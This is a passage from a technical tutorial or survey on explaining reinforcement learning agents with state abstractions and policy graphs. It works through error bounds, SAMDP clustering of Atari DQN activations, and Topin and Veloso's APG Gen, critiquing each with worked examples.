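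Both rules leave some boundaries arbitrary. For example, suppose four states lie at positions 0, 1, 2 and 3 on a line, with a tolerance of 1 for every pair. A procedure that starts from 0 produces {0, 1} and {2, 3}, while one that starts by joining 1 and 2 leaves 0 and 3 on their own. Both groupings satisfy the tolerance, but they give different graphs of the same agent, one with two nodes and the other with three. Someone who sees only one graph can't tell whether a boundary marks a change in behaviour or just reflects where the procedure began.

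### What a planner can lose

Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2017), in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, an extended version of a 2016 conference paper, calculated how much reward an agent can lose by planning with approximately merged states. In their main case, two states may share a group only if the optimal value Q*(s, a) of every action differs between them by at most ε. The planner finds the best policy for the merged model and follows it in the original environment. Its loss is at most

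2ε/(1 − γ)².

The proof starts from the error of up to ε that merging introduces at each step. The discounted sum of these errors puts the merged model's action values off by at most ε/(1 − γ). The planner may overrate one action and underrate another by that much, so its choice can be worse than the best one by up to 2ε/(1 − γ). It can make this mistake on every move, so its total discounted loss is at most 2ε/(1 − γ)².

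With rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, the largest possible value is 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100, so no policy can lose more than 100. The bound on the loss is 20,000ε, which reaches 100 when ε = 0.005. Merging states whose action values differ by 0.005 is therefore enough to make the bound useless. To guarantee a loss of at most 1, ε would have to be at most 0.00005.

Abel and colleagues also bounded the loss when merged states have similar rewards and transition probabilities, which is the approximate form of bisimulation. Abel later reported that other researchers had found a mistake in that proof and tightened the result. If rewards and the probabilities of moving to each group both match within ε, and there are N groups, the corrected bound is

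2ε(1 + γ(N − 1))/(1 − γ)².

With 100 groups and a discount factor of 0.99, the error bound becomes useless once ε reaches about 0.00005. Estimating a probability near one half to that precision would take roughly a hundred million observations, far more than most records of an agent's play contain.

Merging similar states can work well even when the bound is too loose to be useful. Abel and colleagues tested the first kind of merging on five small environments with a discount factor of 0.95, where the largest possible value is 20 and the bound becomes useless at ε = 0.025. In Taxi, a grid in which the agent picks up and delivers passengers, merging with ε between 0.02 and 0.025 reduced the number of states without losing any value, although the bound would have allowed a loss of 16 at ε = 0.02. Merging further, with ε above 0.025, did reduce value. The researchers explain that the agent earns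 nothing in this task once the grouping hides something it needs to reach its goal. In an environment with 100 states and random transitions, exact merging did not reduce the number of states, because no two had identical action values. Raising ε there gradually reduced both the number of states and the value. The researchers also randomised the order in which they considered the states, since their grouping procedure depends on it.

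The bound can help in choosing between groupings even when it is too large to be reassuring. Raman, Milani and Fang (2026), in *Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning*, use it to select the yes-or-no concepts that an interpretable agent acts on. States that match on every selected concept look identical to the agent, so a set of concepts also groups the states. In one of their examples, four positions form a ring, and positions 1 and 3 give a reward. An agent that knows only whether its position is even scores 9.5, while one that knows only whether its position is divisible by three scores 9.1, because it cannot tell position 1 from positions 2 and 4.

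Their algorithm chooses k concepts from a larger bank to minimise the largest difference in action values between states with the same answers for all k concepts. On standard benchmarks and in healthcare environments, its selections recovered hand-curated sets, with equal or better performance. If the estimated action values are off by up to δ, the chosen set's ε is guaranteed to exceed the best achievable one by at most 4δ. At a discount factor of 0.99, however, a δ of 0.00125 is enough on its own to use up the whole bound. The algorithm also uses states sampled from the agent's play, so a pair of very different states missing from the sample can't affect the choice.

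A planner that hasn't finished solving the merged model has a second source of error. Rosas (2026), in *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion*, separates the two:

error in value ≤ (learning error + abstraction error)/(1 − γ).

The learning error measures how far the current estimates are from satisfying the merged model's equations. For an ordinary grouping, the abstraction error is the largest distance between a state and its group's representative. That distance compares each action with its closest match in the other state, so stepping with the left leg in one position can correspond to stepping with the right leg in its mirror image. Rosas proposes starting with a coarse grouping and refining it once the learning error falls to the size of the abstraction error, since more practice with the coarse version would then help little. He controls the level of detail with rate-distortion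 theory, which describes how much information a description must keep to achieve a given accuracy. In tests on small environments, the method performed close to optimally while discarding much of the information about states and actions.

### What a reader can get wrong

Someone who describes a trained agent doesn't use the graph to choose actions. The agent continues to act on its full state and loses no reward, so what matters is how wrong the reader's estimates can be. Suppose the values of merged states under the agent's policy differ by at most ε, and let e be the largest error in a value calculated from the graph. Averaging over the members of a node adds an error of at most ε, and relying on the next node's value adds at most e, discounted by one step. So e ≤ ε + γe, which gives

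e ≤ ε/(1 − γ).

This is the figure that Abel and colleagues obtain for optimal values in the first stage of their proof. The extra factor of 2/(1 − γ) in the planner's bound comes entirely from acting on the wrong values. With a discount factor of 0.99 and values that can reach 100, the difference is large:

| Largest difference in value between merged states (ε) | Most a planner can lose | Largest error in a reader's estimate |
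|---|---|---|
| 0.00005 | 1 | 0.005 |
| 0.0005 | 10 | 0.05 |
| 0.005 | 100 | 0.5 |

For the planner, ε refers to the optimal values of all actions, while for the reader it refers to the values of states under the agent's policy.

Readers of a policy graph usually care more about what the agent will do than about its expected reward. Suppose that for every state in a node, the joint distribution over actions and next nodes is within a total variation distance of δ of the one on the node's edges. Each move then adds at most δ to the error, so over n moves the probability that the graph assigns to any sequence of actions and nodes is off by at most nδ. If δ is 0.01, a prediction about the next ten moves can be off by up to ten percentage points, and after a hundred moves the bound allows any error. When the fetching agent's states are grouped by what it carries, δ is 2/3, because the agent always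 picks up the item from E3 but the edge gives this a probability of 1/3. The bound is then useless after only two moves, because it is greater than 1.

A small tolerance also makes the weights less important. If the members of a node differ by at most ε in their chance of reaching another node, changing the weights changes the probability on that edge by at most ε. *Predictive Representations for Skill Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (Vereecken, Dickens and Russo, 2026) gives an example of the opposite extreme, in which two states are merged even though the same action leads with certainty to a different place from each. Depending on the weights, the merged model can give either destination any probability from 0 to 1.

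Rare events need a tighter tolerance than averages do. With a tolerance of 0.01 on transition probabilities, a state that never leads to the losing cell can share a node with one that leads there once in a hundred moves. Zhang and colleagues prove that safety conditions, value functions and behavioural distances carry over between an environment and its abstraction, but their proof assumes that the abstraction preserves the dynamics exactly. They also give a general method for turning yes-or-no properties into distances that measure how nearly a condition holds.

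### Guarantees for neural policies

None of these calculations is practical when the state is a screen full of pixels. In *DeepMDP* (2019), Gelada and colleagues instead train an encoder, a network that converts each state into a shorter "latent" description, together with a model that predicts rewards and transitions between latent states. The model's reward loss, L_R, is the average error in the predicted reward. Its transition loss, L_P, is the average transport distance between the actual next latent states and the predicted ones.

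The losses lead to a bound by much the same argument as before. Take a policy that chooses its actions from the latent state, and let Δ be the average gap between its value in the environment and its value in the model, over the states it visits in the long run. Let K be the most that the model's value can change per unit of latent distance. One step contributes at most L_R + γK L_P, and the rest of the gap comes from the next state. In the long run, next states have the same distribution as current ones, so their average gap is also Δ. Therefore Δ ≤ L_R + γK L_P + γΔ, or

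Δ ≤ (L_R + γK L_P)/(1 − γ).

This bound limits only the average gap. If it is 0.5 and values can reach 100, a state that accounts for fewer than one in 200 visits could have the largest possible error without violating the bound. A bound for every state would need the largest losses over all states, which no finite sample of play from a large environment can establish. The average bound also applies only to the distribution of states over which the losses were averaged, so it doesn't cover different situations the agent encounters later.

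The guarantee is also limited to policies that act on the latent state. A trained network may distinguish two screens that the encoder merges, and act differently on each. In *Distillation of RL Policies with Formal Guarantees via Variational Abstraction of Markov Decision Processes* (2022), Delgrange and colleagues replace the trained network with a simpler policy that imitates it but acts on latent states. They use a variational autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and reconstruct data, to learn this policy along with a finite set of latent states and a model of the transitions between them. They then run the simpler policy and estimate its losses from the states it visits, with a stated level of confidence. The resulting guarantee applies to the simpler policy, averaged over its own long-run distribution of states, and doesn't cover the original network.

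Sampling adds to the uncertainty. By Hoeffding's inequality, estimating the average of a quantity between 0 and 1 to within 0.01 with 99 per cent confidence takes about 26,500 independent samples. At a discount factor of 0.99, an uncertainty of 0.01 in the reward loss becomes an uncertainty of 1 in the value.

A policy graph of the latent model is therefore a certified description of the distilled agent only. Anyone who wants to rely on it for the original agent must either check separately that the two behave alike or replace the original with the distilled agent.

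### Keeping success without keeping behaviour

Agents built on large language models usually base each action on the full history of observations and actions, which grows as the task proceeds. In *Learning Compact State Abstractions for LLM Agents*, Chittepu, Addanki and colleagues (2026) looked for a shorter record that would work as well for the same agent. A small program combines the previous record with the latest action and observation, and the model sees only the updated record. The researchers searched for good programs with a genetic algorithm that used a language model to propose changes and selected versions by how well the agent performed with them.

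They tested the method on ten families of tasks in two text-based environments: ALFWorld, which simulates household chores, and ScienceWorld, which simulates elementary science experiments. The programs cut the average length of the model's input by up to 71 per cent in ALFWorld and 57 per cent in ScienceWorld. The success rate was 1.7 percentage points higher than with the full history, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −1.8 to +5.3, so the experiment detected no systematic difference.

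Chittepu and colleagues deliberately judged the programs by the agent's success rather than by whether it took the same actions as the agent that reads the full history. They prove that the two agents' success rates differ by at most the total difference in their action probabilities, added up over the whole task. Similar success doesn't imply similar actions, because many tasks have several solutions. Not requiring the actions to match allows shorter records, but it also allows the agent to solve the task in a new way. A person can read the program and see exactly what information the agent running on the short record carries forward, but the agent that reads the full history may be using different information.

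## How are a network's activations clustered into a graph of behaviour?

Comparing the rewards and transitions of whole screens of pixels is impractical, but a trained network's activations already describe each screen more compactly. Researchers at the Technion in Israel used these activations to draw policy graphs of agents that play Atari games. *Visualizing Dynamics* (Ben Zrihem, Zahavy and Mannor, 2016) briefly introduced the automatic method. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Discovers Internal Models* (Baram, Zahavy and Mannor, 2016) detailed the semi-aggregated MDP (SAMDP), and *Graying the black box* (Zahavy, Baram and Mannor, 2016) combined the SAMDP with an earlier manual analysis.

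The agents were deep Q-networks (DQNs). A DQN takes the last few frames of a game and estimates Q(s, a), the value of each action. The agent picks the action with the highest estimate. The last hidden layer has 512 units, and each action value is a weighted sum of their activations. Two states with nearly the same activations therefore have nearly the same estimated action values, and usually the same chosen action. They may still lead to different states, so similar activations meet only half of the test for exact merging.

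### Why group states and moves together?

Grouping states makes a graph smaller but doesn't reduce the number of steps the agent takes, most of which stay inside a node. Another way to simplify a long game is to describe it in skills. A skill is a course of action lasting several moves, such as "carry the item back", with a set of states where it can start, a policy to follow and a rule for stopping. Skills describe the game in fewer steps, but they don't reduce the number of ground states, and someone first has to find out which skills the agent has.

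Zahavy and colleagues used the clusters to define the agent's skills. In a SAMDP, a skill is whatever the agent does between entering one cluster and entering the next. Baram and colleagues argue that this works when most moves stay within a cluster.

When we grouped the fetching agent's states by what it carries, the edge to the carrying node gave a 1/3 chance of picking up the item on each move. A SAMDP with the same two nodes records that the agent stays in the empty-handed node for three moves and then enters the carrying node with probability 1. A reader who knows when the agent entered the empty-handed node can therefore tell exactly when it will pick up the item. A SAMDP stores only the average length of a skill, but the average is exact here because every visit lasts three moves.

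The researchers' own first example is a close relative of the fetching agent. In a small maze, an agent has to reach a ball and return to its starting point. Each state consists of two coordinates, x and y, and a marker b, which is 0 before the agent reaches the ball and 1 afterwards. The outward and return routes overlap, so clustering on the coordinates alone mixes the two directions. The researchers therefore changed the coordinates to

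φ(x, y) = (x, y) if b = 0, and (2L − x, y) if b = 1,

where L is the width of the maze. This places the return journey in a mirror image of the maze, next to the original, and the clusters then line up with the skills.

With L = 4, the same formula places the fetching agent's six states E1, E2, E3, C4, C3 and C2 at 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6. Even a good representation like this one doesn't determine how many clusters there should be. Splitting the line into two compact clusters separates the empty-handed states from the carrying ones, while splitting it into three gives {1, 2}, {3, 4} and {5, 6}, where the middle cluster combines E3, in which the agent goes right, with C4, in which it goes left.

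The researchers knew that b mattered and built the transformation around it. The maze shows that clustering can recover an agent's skills when the representation already separates the right situations. The Atari games test whether a network learns such a representation by itself.

### From recorded screens to clusters

For each game, the researchers let a trained agent play with a small share of random moves. They recorded 120,000 states in the order the agent visited them, each with its 512 activations and the network's value estimates. They reduced the 512 activations to 50 numbers with principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the directions in which the data vary most, and then reduced those 50 to two with t-SNE, a method for drawing high-dimensional data as a flat map.

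For each point, t-SNE converts the distances to the other points into probabilities that they are its neighbours. It then arranges the points on a plane so that the neighbour probabilities there match the original ones as closely as possible. A setting called perplexity controls roughly how many neighbours count for each point. Baram and colleagues set it to 30, which is one for every 4,000 recorded states.

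Each state now had two map coordinates. The researchers added the network's value estimate as a third, rescaled all three to have the same spread, and clustered the points with a version of k-means. The ordinary algorithm starts with K cluster centres, assigns each point to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats until nothing changes. It ignores the order of the states, so a trajectory that runs along a boundary can switch back and forth between two clusters.

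To prevent this, the researchers compared each centre with a stretch of the trajectory instead of a single point. State x_t goes to cluster i if

Σ ‖x_u − μ_i‖² ≤ Σ ‖x_u − μ_j‖² for every cluster j,

where μ_i is the centre of cluster i and both sums run over the times u from t − w to t + w. Suppose three consecutive states have the values 2, 6 and 2 on a single coordinate, and the centres of two clusters are at 2 and 6. Ordinary k-means puts the middle state in the second cluster. With w = 1, the total squared distance is 0 + 16 + 0 = 16 from the first centre and 16 + 0 + 16 = 32 from the second, so the middle state joins its neighbours in the first.

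Using a window of neighbouring frames to assign each frame to a cluster removes flicker between clusters, but it can also hide a real event that lasts only one or two frames. In Breakout, Baram and colleagues found that a narrow window gave compact clusters with complicated transitions between them, while a wide window gave looser clusters that the agent stayed in for longer.

The researchers tried every number of clusters from 15 to 25, with w from 1 to 7. They chose 15 to 25 clusters because smaller models were too simple and larger ones too cumbersome to analyse. The number of nodes therefore reflects what a person can read, and is little evidence of how many distinct situations the network recognises.

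### Lengths, rewards and probabilities

The remaining quantities come from the recorded games. The length k of the skill from cluster i to cluster j is the average number of states the agent passes through between entering i and leaving for j. The reward of the skill is the average of

r₁ + γr₂ + … + γᵏ⁻¹r_k,

the discounted rewards collected on the way. A skill from i to j ends in j by definition, so the only uncertainty is which skill the agent will follow from i. The share of exits from i that lead to j gives that probability.

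A cluster often has several exits, even though the Atari emulator is deterministic and so are a DQN's choices, apart from the random moves. Zahavy and colleagues give two reasons for this. Random moves add up over the length of a skill, and a cluster may combine situations in which the agent does different things, as happened when we grouped the fetching agent's states by position.

The researchers then simplified the graph by ignoring skills shorter than two steps and cutting every transition with a probability below 0.1. The second cut removes rare moves by design. Suppose an agent leaves a cluster 40 times in a game and loses a life after one exit in 20. It loses about two lives a game this way, but the graph has no edge for that transition. A graph like this can show an agent's habits, but a missing edge is not evidence that the agent never makes the move.

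### Choosing among the candidates

The two ranges give 77 combinations of cluster number and window size. Repeated runs of the same combination can also differ, because k-means starts from random centres. The researchers scored each candidate on four criteria. In the table, n_i is the number of states in cluster i and P_ij is the probability of moving from cluster i to cluster j.

| Criterion | Calculation | What a low score indicates |
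|---|---|---|
| Value error | ‖v − v_SAMDP‖ / ‖v‖ | The model's values are close to the network's |
| Inertia | Total squared distance of the states from their nearest cluster centres | Clusters are compact |
| Intensity factor | Moves between clusters, relative to moves within them | The agent stays in each cluster for a long time |
| Entropy | −Σ n_i Σ P_ij log P_ij | Most clusters have one or two likely exits |

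Baram and colleagues define the intensity factor the other way up, so in their paper a high score is good.

For the first criterion, all three papers print the formula

v_SAMDP = (I + γᵏP)⁻¹ r,

where I is the identity matrix, P the table of transition probabilities and r the list of rewards. The plus sign is wrong. For clusters, the value equation becomes v = r + γᵏPv, and solving it for v gives (I − γᵏP)⁻¹ r. If two clusters lead to each other, each skill earns 1 and γᵏ is 0.9, the correct value is 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, while the printed formula gives 1/1.9, or about 0.53. The researchers report that the model's values closely match the network's, which would be surprising if their program had used the plus sign, so this is probably a printing error.

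v is the average of the network's own estimates in each cluster, because the true values are unknown. A low value error therefore shows agreement with the network's predictions, which may differ from the score the agent earns. The test is also easier to pass because value was one of the three coordinates used for clustering, so each cluster already contains states with similar estimates.

To combine the criteria, the researchers ranked the candidates on each one and took the top p from each list, increasing p until some candidate appeared in all four. This selects the model whose worst rank across the four criteria is best. For example, a model that ranks fourth, fourth, third and fourth beats one that ranks first, ninth, second and fifth. In their workshop paper, Ben Zrihem and colleagues used a simpler rule. They used 20 clusters and w = 2, and chose the model with the lowest entropy in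 160 runs.

They also built 10,000 models from random clusters, and none scored better than the chosen one. This is strong evidence that the chosen model's score isn't due to chance, but random clusters are a weak baseline. If we assign states at random to 20 equal clusters, about 95 per cent of moves will cross from one cluster to another, and each cluster will be spread over the whole map. Almost any method that groups neighbouring or consecutive states would do better on compactness and length of stay. Clusters of raw screens, or of activations from an untrained network, would have been a stronger baseline and shown how much of the structure comes from what the agent learned.

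### What the maps showed in three games

In Breakout, a ball bounces off a paddle and destroys bricks at the top of the screen. A good strategy is to dig a tunnel through one side of the bricks and send the ball above them, where it keeps scoring with little danger of being lost. On the map, Zahavy and colleagues found three clusters in which the agent digs a tunnel on the left. The agent stays in these clusters until the tunnel is open, then passes through a single point on the map to another set of clusters, where the ball moves above and below the bricks. The automatic graph recovered most of this structure.

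One cluster included screens produced by an emulator bug that sometimes lets the ball through an unfinished tunnel. The network gave these screens the same high value as those with a complete tunnel. The researchers take this as evidence that the representation reflects how the game works as well as how it looks. The evidence is suggestive, but screens where the ball has passed through an unfinished tunnel also look unusual, so the network may be responding only to their appearance.

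Colouring the map by time showed that when only a few bricks were left, the agent kept returning to the same states, with the ball bouncing in a fixed pattern that hit none of them.

Seaquest is a harder game, in which the agent steers a submarine, shoots enemies, collects divers and has to surface for air before its oxygen runs out. The agent loses a life if it surfaces without a diver and earns a bonus if it surfaces with six. The DQN scored about 5,000 points, compared with about 100,000 for human experts. The map of its activations was divided mainly by oxygen level and by whether the agent had collected a diver. With a diver on board, the agent kept shooting until its oxygen was low, then surfaced to refuel. This refuelling skill had two entry zones and one common ending. In a separate cluster, the agent refuelled less well, surfacing before it had used up its oxygen.

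The agent handled divers badly. It sometimes shot at them, never collected more than two, and never visited the bottom of the screen. Its value estimates did not rise when a diver was available or on board. The researchers link this to the delay before collecting divers brings any reward, and to DQN training, which limits every reward to between −1 and 1 and so shrinks the bonus for a full load. They based these findings on saliency maps as well as clusters. The maps mark the pixels that most affect the network's value estimate, and in one example the network responded to a diver that the agent was shooting at.

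In Pacman, the clusters corresponded to the number of bricks left to eat and the agent's position. The agent collected the four bonus bricks in a regular order: bottom left, top right, bottom right, top left. In another cluster, it stayed in the top left-hand corner, away from the ghosts. States with a bonus box on the screen had lower values than one would expect from the box's 100 points. Rewards were limited in training, so the box counted for no more than an ordinary brick worth one point.

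The maps also contained clusters that came from how the researchers had prepared the data rather than from a phase of strategy. At the start of a game there are no earlier frames, so the DQN receives blank ones, and these opening states formed isolated clusters with wrong value predictions.

### Ejecting from games that go badly

A graph can fit recorded play without being useful for anything else, so the researchers also tested its predictions. In one test, they used the model to identify the best exit from each cluster, then checked whether the agent scored higher in games where it took that exit more often. For most clusters, the correlation was positive.

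They also tested an "eject button", meant for systems that hand control to a person when something is going wrong. They built a SAMDP from 100 games, then estimated its transition probabilities twice, once from the highest-scoring games and once from the lowest-scoring. During each of 60 test games, they compared how likely the game's moves were under each set of probabilities, and ended the game once the moves became more likely under the low-scoring set.

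For example, suppose the agent moves from cluster A to B with probability 0.8 in good games and 0.5 in bad ones, and otherwise moves to C. A move to B multiplies the odds of a good game by 0.8/0.5 = 1.6, and a move to C multiplies them by 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. Together, one move of each kind multiplies the odds by 0.64. If the odds started even, the game is now more likely to be bad than good, so the button ends it.

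Baram and colleagues report these average scores:

| Game | All test games | Games not ejected | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 293 | 400 | +36% |
| Seaquest | 5,641 | 6,780 | +20% |
| Pacman | 230 | 241 | +4.7% |

Both papers call this a gain in performance, but the agent didn't play any better. The second column leaves out the games the model predicted would go badly. Suppose an agent scores 100 in five games and 300 in five others, for an average of 200. Dropping three of the low-scoring games raises the average to about 243, an increase of 21 per cent. To find out whether ejecting helps, someone would have to take over the dropped games and include those scores.

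The experiment does support the claim that moves between clusters give some warning of a low score, clearly in Breakout and Seaquest and weakly in Pacman. A fall in the network's value estimate might give the same warning without a graph. Zahavy and colleagues also computed the features of all the states before separating out the test games, so information from those games leaked into the map on which the model was built. Ordinary t-SNE arranges a fixed collection of points and has no rule for placing a new one, so a working eject button would need some other way to locate the current screen.

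### What t-SNE distorts and what people add

k-means clusters points by their distances in the t-SNE map, which t-SNE wasn't designed to preserve. t-SNE heavily penalises placing close neighbours far apart, but puts much less weight on the distances between points that were never neighbours. The gap between two groups of points may therefore be a poor guide to how different their activations are, and the size of a group may be a poor guide to how varied its states are. k-means also favours round clusters, so it may cut a long, curved group into pieces that don't match any distinction in the network's activations.

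Consecutive frames of a game look much alike, so when only about 30 neighbours count, many of them may come from the same few seconds of play. An island can then be a stretch of one game instead of a situation that recurs in many games. The time window strengthens this tendency because it favours grouping consecutive states together.

The researchers tried clustering the activations without t-SNE, but preferred to use the t-SNE map because it was fast and gave "nice results". Baram and colleagues acknowledge that their skills inherit the clustering method's artefacts. Zhang, Lieffers and Pyarelal (2025), in *Enhancing Interpretability in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Semantic Clustering*, criticise t-SNE more directly, calling it unstable. They found that halving the number of states or changing the random seed altered the map and broke up its clusters. They were promoting an alternative,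 but the weakness they describe follows from how t-SNE works, and anyone can check for it by running the method twice.

People also did much of the interpretation. For the manual analysis, the researchers wrote programs to extract features from each game, such as the ball's direction, the oxygen level or the distance to the nearest ghost, and coloured the map by these features. They could see that the map was divided by oxygen level because they had chosen to measure it. Ben Zrihem and colleagues describe reading the map by hand as tedious and dependent on "an experienced eye".

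The automatic version removes this work from the clustering, but a person still has to interpret the numbered nodes it produces by looking at an average image of each node's screens. Ben Zrihem and colleagues could easily recognise tunnel digging in a Breakout cluster with one main exit, but two clusters with many exits had blurred images and no obvious skill. Later methods label nodes automatically. In this method, "hiding from the ghosts" is a viewer's interpretation of an agent that stays in a corner, and the clusters alone can't establish why it goes there.

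A larger claim in these papers is that the network succeeds because it has learned an internal model of the game. The clusters show that activations differ between, say, digging and playing above the bricks. But nobody altered the activations to see whether the agent's play changed, so we don't know from this evidence whether the agent relies on these divisions. A DQN also keeps nothing from one decision to the next beyond its last few frames, whereas the activations of an agent with a memory can differ even when the screens are identical.

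### Clustering while the agent learns

Zhang and colleagues' alternative builds the clusters during training, so that nobody has to find them afterwards. They first described it in *Exploring Semantic Clustering in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Video Games* (2024). Their network extracts features from the screen, and a second part of the network reduces these to a point z on a plane. A vector quantizer, which replaces a point with the nearest entry in a short learned list called a codebook, then picks the cluster

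c = the i for which ‖z − e_i‖ is smallest,

where e₁, e₂ and so on are the entries. The network combines the chosen code with the original features, and the policy chooses an action from both. Early in training the clusters are still poor, so a control factor keeps their influence small and increases it as the agent learns.

This solves the problem of new screens, because the trained network can place any screen on the plane. It also explains much of the method's stability. In their conference slides, Zhang and colleagues report that the clusters persisted when they halved the sample and when they changed the seed. The first result follows from the method, because a trained network maps a screen to the same point regardless of how many other screens are in the sample. Training a second agent from scratch is a harder test, because that agent might learn a different codebook.

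Zhang and colleagues tested the method on Procgen, a set of games with automatically generated levels. They argue that Atari's fixed scenes make it hard to tell whether a network groups screens by meaning or by matching pixels. In Procgen the scenery changes, so a cluster that recurs across levels is less likely to depend on one particular picture. One cluster contained small jumps, and another contained moments when the character touches a mushroom. In the game Ninja, the same clusters appeared in several runs. Viewers gave average ratings of about 4.1 to 4.5 out of 5 when asked whether the clips in a cluster showed the same skill, matched its description and helped them understand the agent's decisions.

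The drawback, as with a distilled policy, is that the method describes a new agent. The code feeds into the policy, so adding the module changes the network being explained. The new agent's scores were comparable to those of the same training algorithm without the module, and changing the number of codebook entries didn't lower them.

Even in the new agent, the policy receives the full features as well as the code, so it can choose different actions on two screens with the same code. When Zhang and colleagues explored the map for Ninja interactively, they found smaller clusters within the main ones. Counting moves between codes would give a policy graph in the usual way, but its nodes could mix different behaviours, as those of a SAMDP can.

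## How does splitting on important features produce a policy graph?

In *Generation of Policy-Level Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, Topin and Veloso divide the states using yes-or-no features that already have names, such as "the agent has item 3". Each node of the resulting abstract policy graph (APG) therefore comes with a description, whereas a SAMDP node is a numbered cluster that someone has to interpret by looking at average screens.

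APG Gen takes as input the agent's policy, its value function and a set of recorded transitions. The policy must be deterministic, but the agent can have learned it in any way. The agent can also base its actions on pixels or any other input, because APG Gen uses the yes-or-no features only to group states.

1. Discard every recorded transition in which the action isn't the one the current policy would take. Records often come from training, when the agent was following older policies.
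2. Sort the remaining transitions into groups by action.
3. In each group, calculate how important each feature is for the value of the states.
4. Find the highest importance in any group, and split that group into the states where the feature is false and those where it is true. Recalculate the importances in the two new groups.
5. Repeat step 4 until no importance in any group exceeds a threshold ε.
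6. Make each group a node and count transitions to get the edge probabilities, as for any policy graph. Transitions that end the game lead to a special end node.

APG Gen uses information about where transitions lead only in step 6, after the groups are final. Unlike partition refinement, it relies on the value function to indicate which states have similar futures.

Step 1 removes old actions from the record, but the states in it still reflect how often the agent visited them in the past. If the agent spent much of its training in a region it now avoids, states from that region still count heavily in the edge probabilities of any node whose states lead to different nodes.

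### Measuring importance

The importance measure comes from Zien, Krämer and colleagues (2009), in *The Feature Importance Ranking Measure*, who designed it to show which features matter to any trained predictor. For a yes-or-no feature f in a group c, it is

I_f(c) = (q₀ − q₁) √(p₀p₁),

where q₀ and q₁ are the average values of the states in which f is false and true, and p₀ and p₁ are the shares of those states in the group. Someone who knows only whether f is true would expect a value of q₀ or q₁. Across the group, that expectation has a variance of p₀p₁(q₀ − q₁)², and the formula is its square root with the sign kept. The sign shows whether the feature goes with higher or lower values, and APG Gen uses only the size.

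APG Gen calculates the importance of every feature in one pass through a group. It looks up each state's value once, adds it to a running total for each feature that is false in that state, and subtracts those totals from the overall total to get the figures for "true". A pass takes time proportional to the number of features times the size of the group. A feature that never varies within a group has an importance of zero, so APG Gen can't split on the same feature twice along one branch. This means the number of passes that include a given transition grows at most in proportion to the number of features. The worst-case running time is therefore proportional to |F|² × N, where |F| is the number of features and N is the number of transitions.

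### Making an item from four parts

Topin and Veloso tested APG Gen in PrereqWorld, an artificial production task. There are m items, and the agent can hold at most one of each. To make an item, the agent must hold that item's prerequisites, which are some of the other items. Making the item normally uses them up, but the agent keeps each one with probability ρ, so the environment is deterministic when ρ is 0. Each action attempts to make one item, and it does nothing if the agent already has the item or lacks a prerequisite. A state consists of m yes-or-no features, one for each item. Every action gives a reward of −1 except the one that makes the target item and ends the run.

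One of their instances is small enough to work through by hand. The target is item 1, which requires items 3 and 4. Item 3 requires item 4, and item 4 requires nothing. Item 2 also requires items 3 and 4, but it isn't needed to make item 1. An agent that starts with nothing makes item 4, uses it to make item 3, makes another item 4, and then makes item 1.

| Items held | Action | Value |
|---|---|---|
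| None, or only 2 | make 4 | −3 |
| 4, or 2 and 4 | make 3 | −2 |
| 3, or 2 and 3 | make 4 | −1 |
| 3 and 4, or 2, 3 and 4 | make 1 | 0 |

Suppose the record contains one transition from each of these eight states. Sorting by action gives a "make 4" group of four states and two other groups of two states each. In each of the two smaller groups, all the values are equal, so every importance is zero. In the "make 4" group, the average value is −2 with or without item 2, so item 2's importance is also zero. For item 3, the average is −3 without it and −1 with it, and half the states have it, so its importance is 2 × √(½ · ½) = 1.

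With ε = 0.9, APG Gen splits the group on item 3 and stops. The graph is then a straight line: make 4, make 3, make 4, make 1, with a probability of 1 on every edge. Its four nodes describe eight states exactly, and the graph leaves out item 2.

Topin and Veloso set ε to 1. Their algorithm splits a group only if a feature's importance is greater than ε, so here it stops with three nodes. In this graph, "make 4" leads half the time to "make 3" and half the time to "make 1", while "make 3" always leads back to "make 4". From "make 4", the graph gives a one in four chance that the agent will make item 3 at least twice, which the real agent never does. A record with a different mix of states wouldn't lead to another split, because √(p₀p₁) is largest when the two shares are equal.

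They chose 1 because a useless action wastes one move, which makes 1 the smallest gap between the best action and the second-best. They also report that the graphs consistently predicted the agent's actions correctly in deterministic instances. The algorithm as printed would not always predict correctly in this instance, so either their program differed slightly or such cases were rare in the larger instances they tested.

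### What the threshold lets through

Topin and Veloso interpret the importance of a yes-or-no feature as the expected change in value when the feature switches from 0 to 1. If so, once every importance is at most ε, changing any one feature should change the value by no more than ε on average. Zien and colleagues instead derive that the importance is the change in value when the feature rises by one standard deviation, measured along a line fitted to the average values at 0 and 1. The standard deviation of a yes-or-no feature is √(p₀p₁), where p₀ and p₁ are the probabilities of 0 and 1. This is at most ½, so going from 0 to 1 covers at least two standard deviations.

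A feature can therefore shift the average value by 2ε without causing a split, and a rare feature can shift it much further:

| Feature is true in | √(p₀p₁) | Largest shift in average value without a split |
|---|---|---|
| 1 state in 2 | 0.5 | 2ε |
| 1 state in 10 | 0.3 | 3.3ε |
| 1 state in 100 | 0.099 | 10ε |
| 1 state in 1,000 | 0.032 | 32ε |

Suppose a warning light is on in one of every 1,000 recorded states and lowers the value by 30. Its importance is about 0.95, which is below a threshold of ε = 1, so APG Gen leaves the states with the light on in the same node as the others. Comparing q₀ − q₁ directly with the threshold would make APG Gen split on the light, but a single unusual state in a large group could then also force a split.

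Small effects can also add up. For example, ten independent features might each be true in half the states and each add 2 to the value. With ε = 1, none of them causes a split, but the value is 20 higher when all ten are true than when all are false. Merged states can therefore differ in value by more than the ε in APG Gen, so this ε can't be used directly in the error bounds for merging similar states.

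The difference between two averages can reflect a correlation between features rather than the effect of changing one of them. If a red light comes on whenever the battery is low, the light and the battery have the same importance even if the agent ignores the light. Zien and colleagues wanted this behaviour because it lets the measure identify informative features that a predictor doesn't use directly. In APG Gen, however, a node's description may mention the light when the agent is responding to the battery.

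### Features that matter only together

Suppose an agent pulls a handle in four states that differ only in the positions of two switches. If the switches match, a door opens and the value is −1. If they don't, the door stays shut and the agent has to go around it, so the value is −3.

| Switch 1 | Switch 2 | Value |
|---|---|---|
| off | off | −1 |
| off | on | −3 |
| on | off | −3 |
| on | on | −1 |

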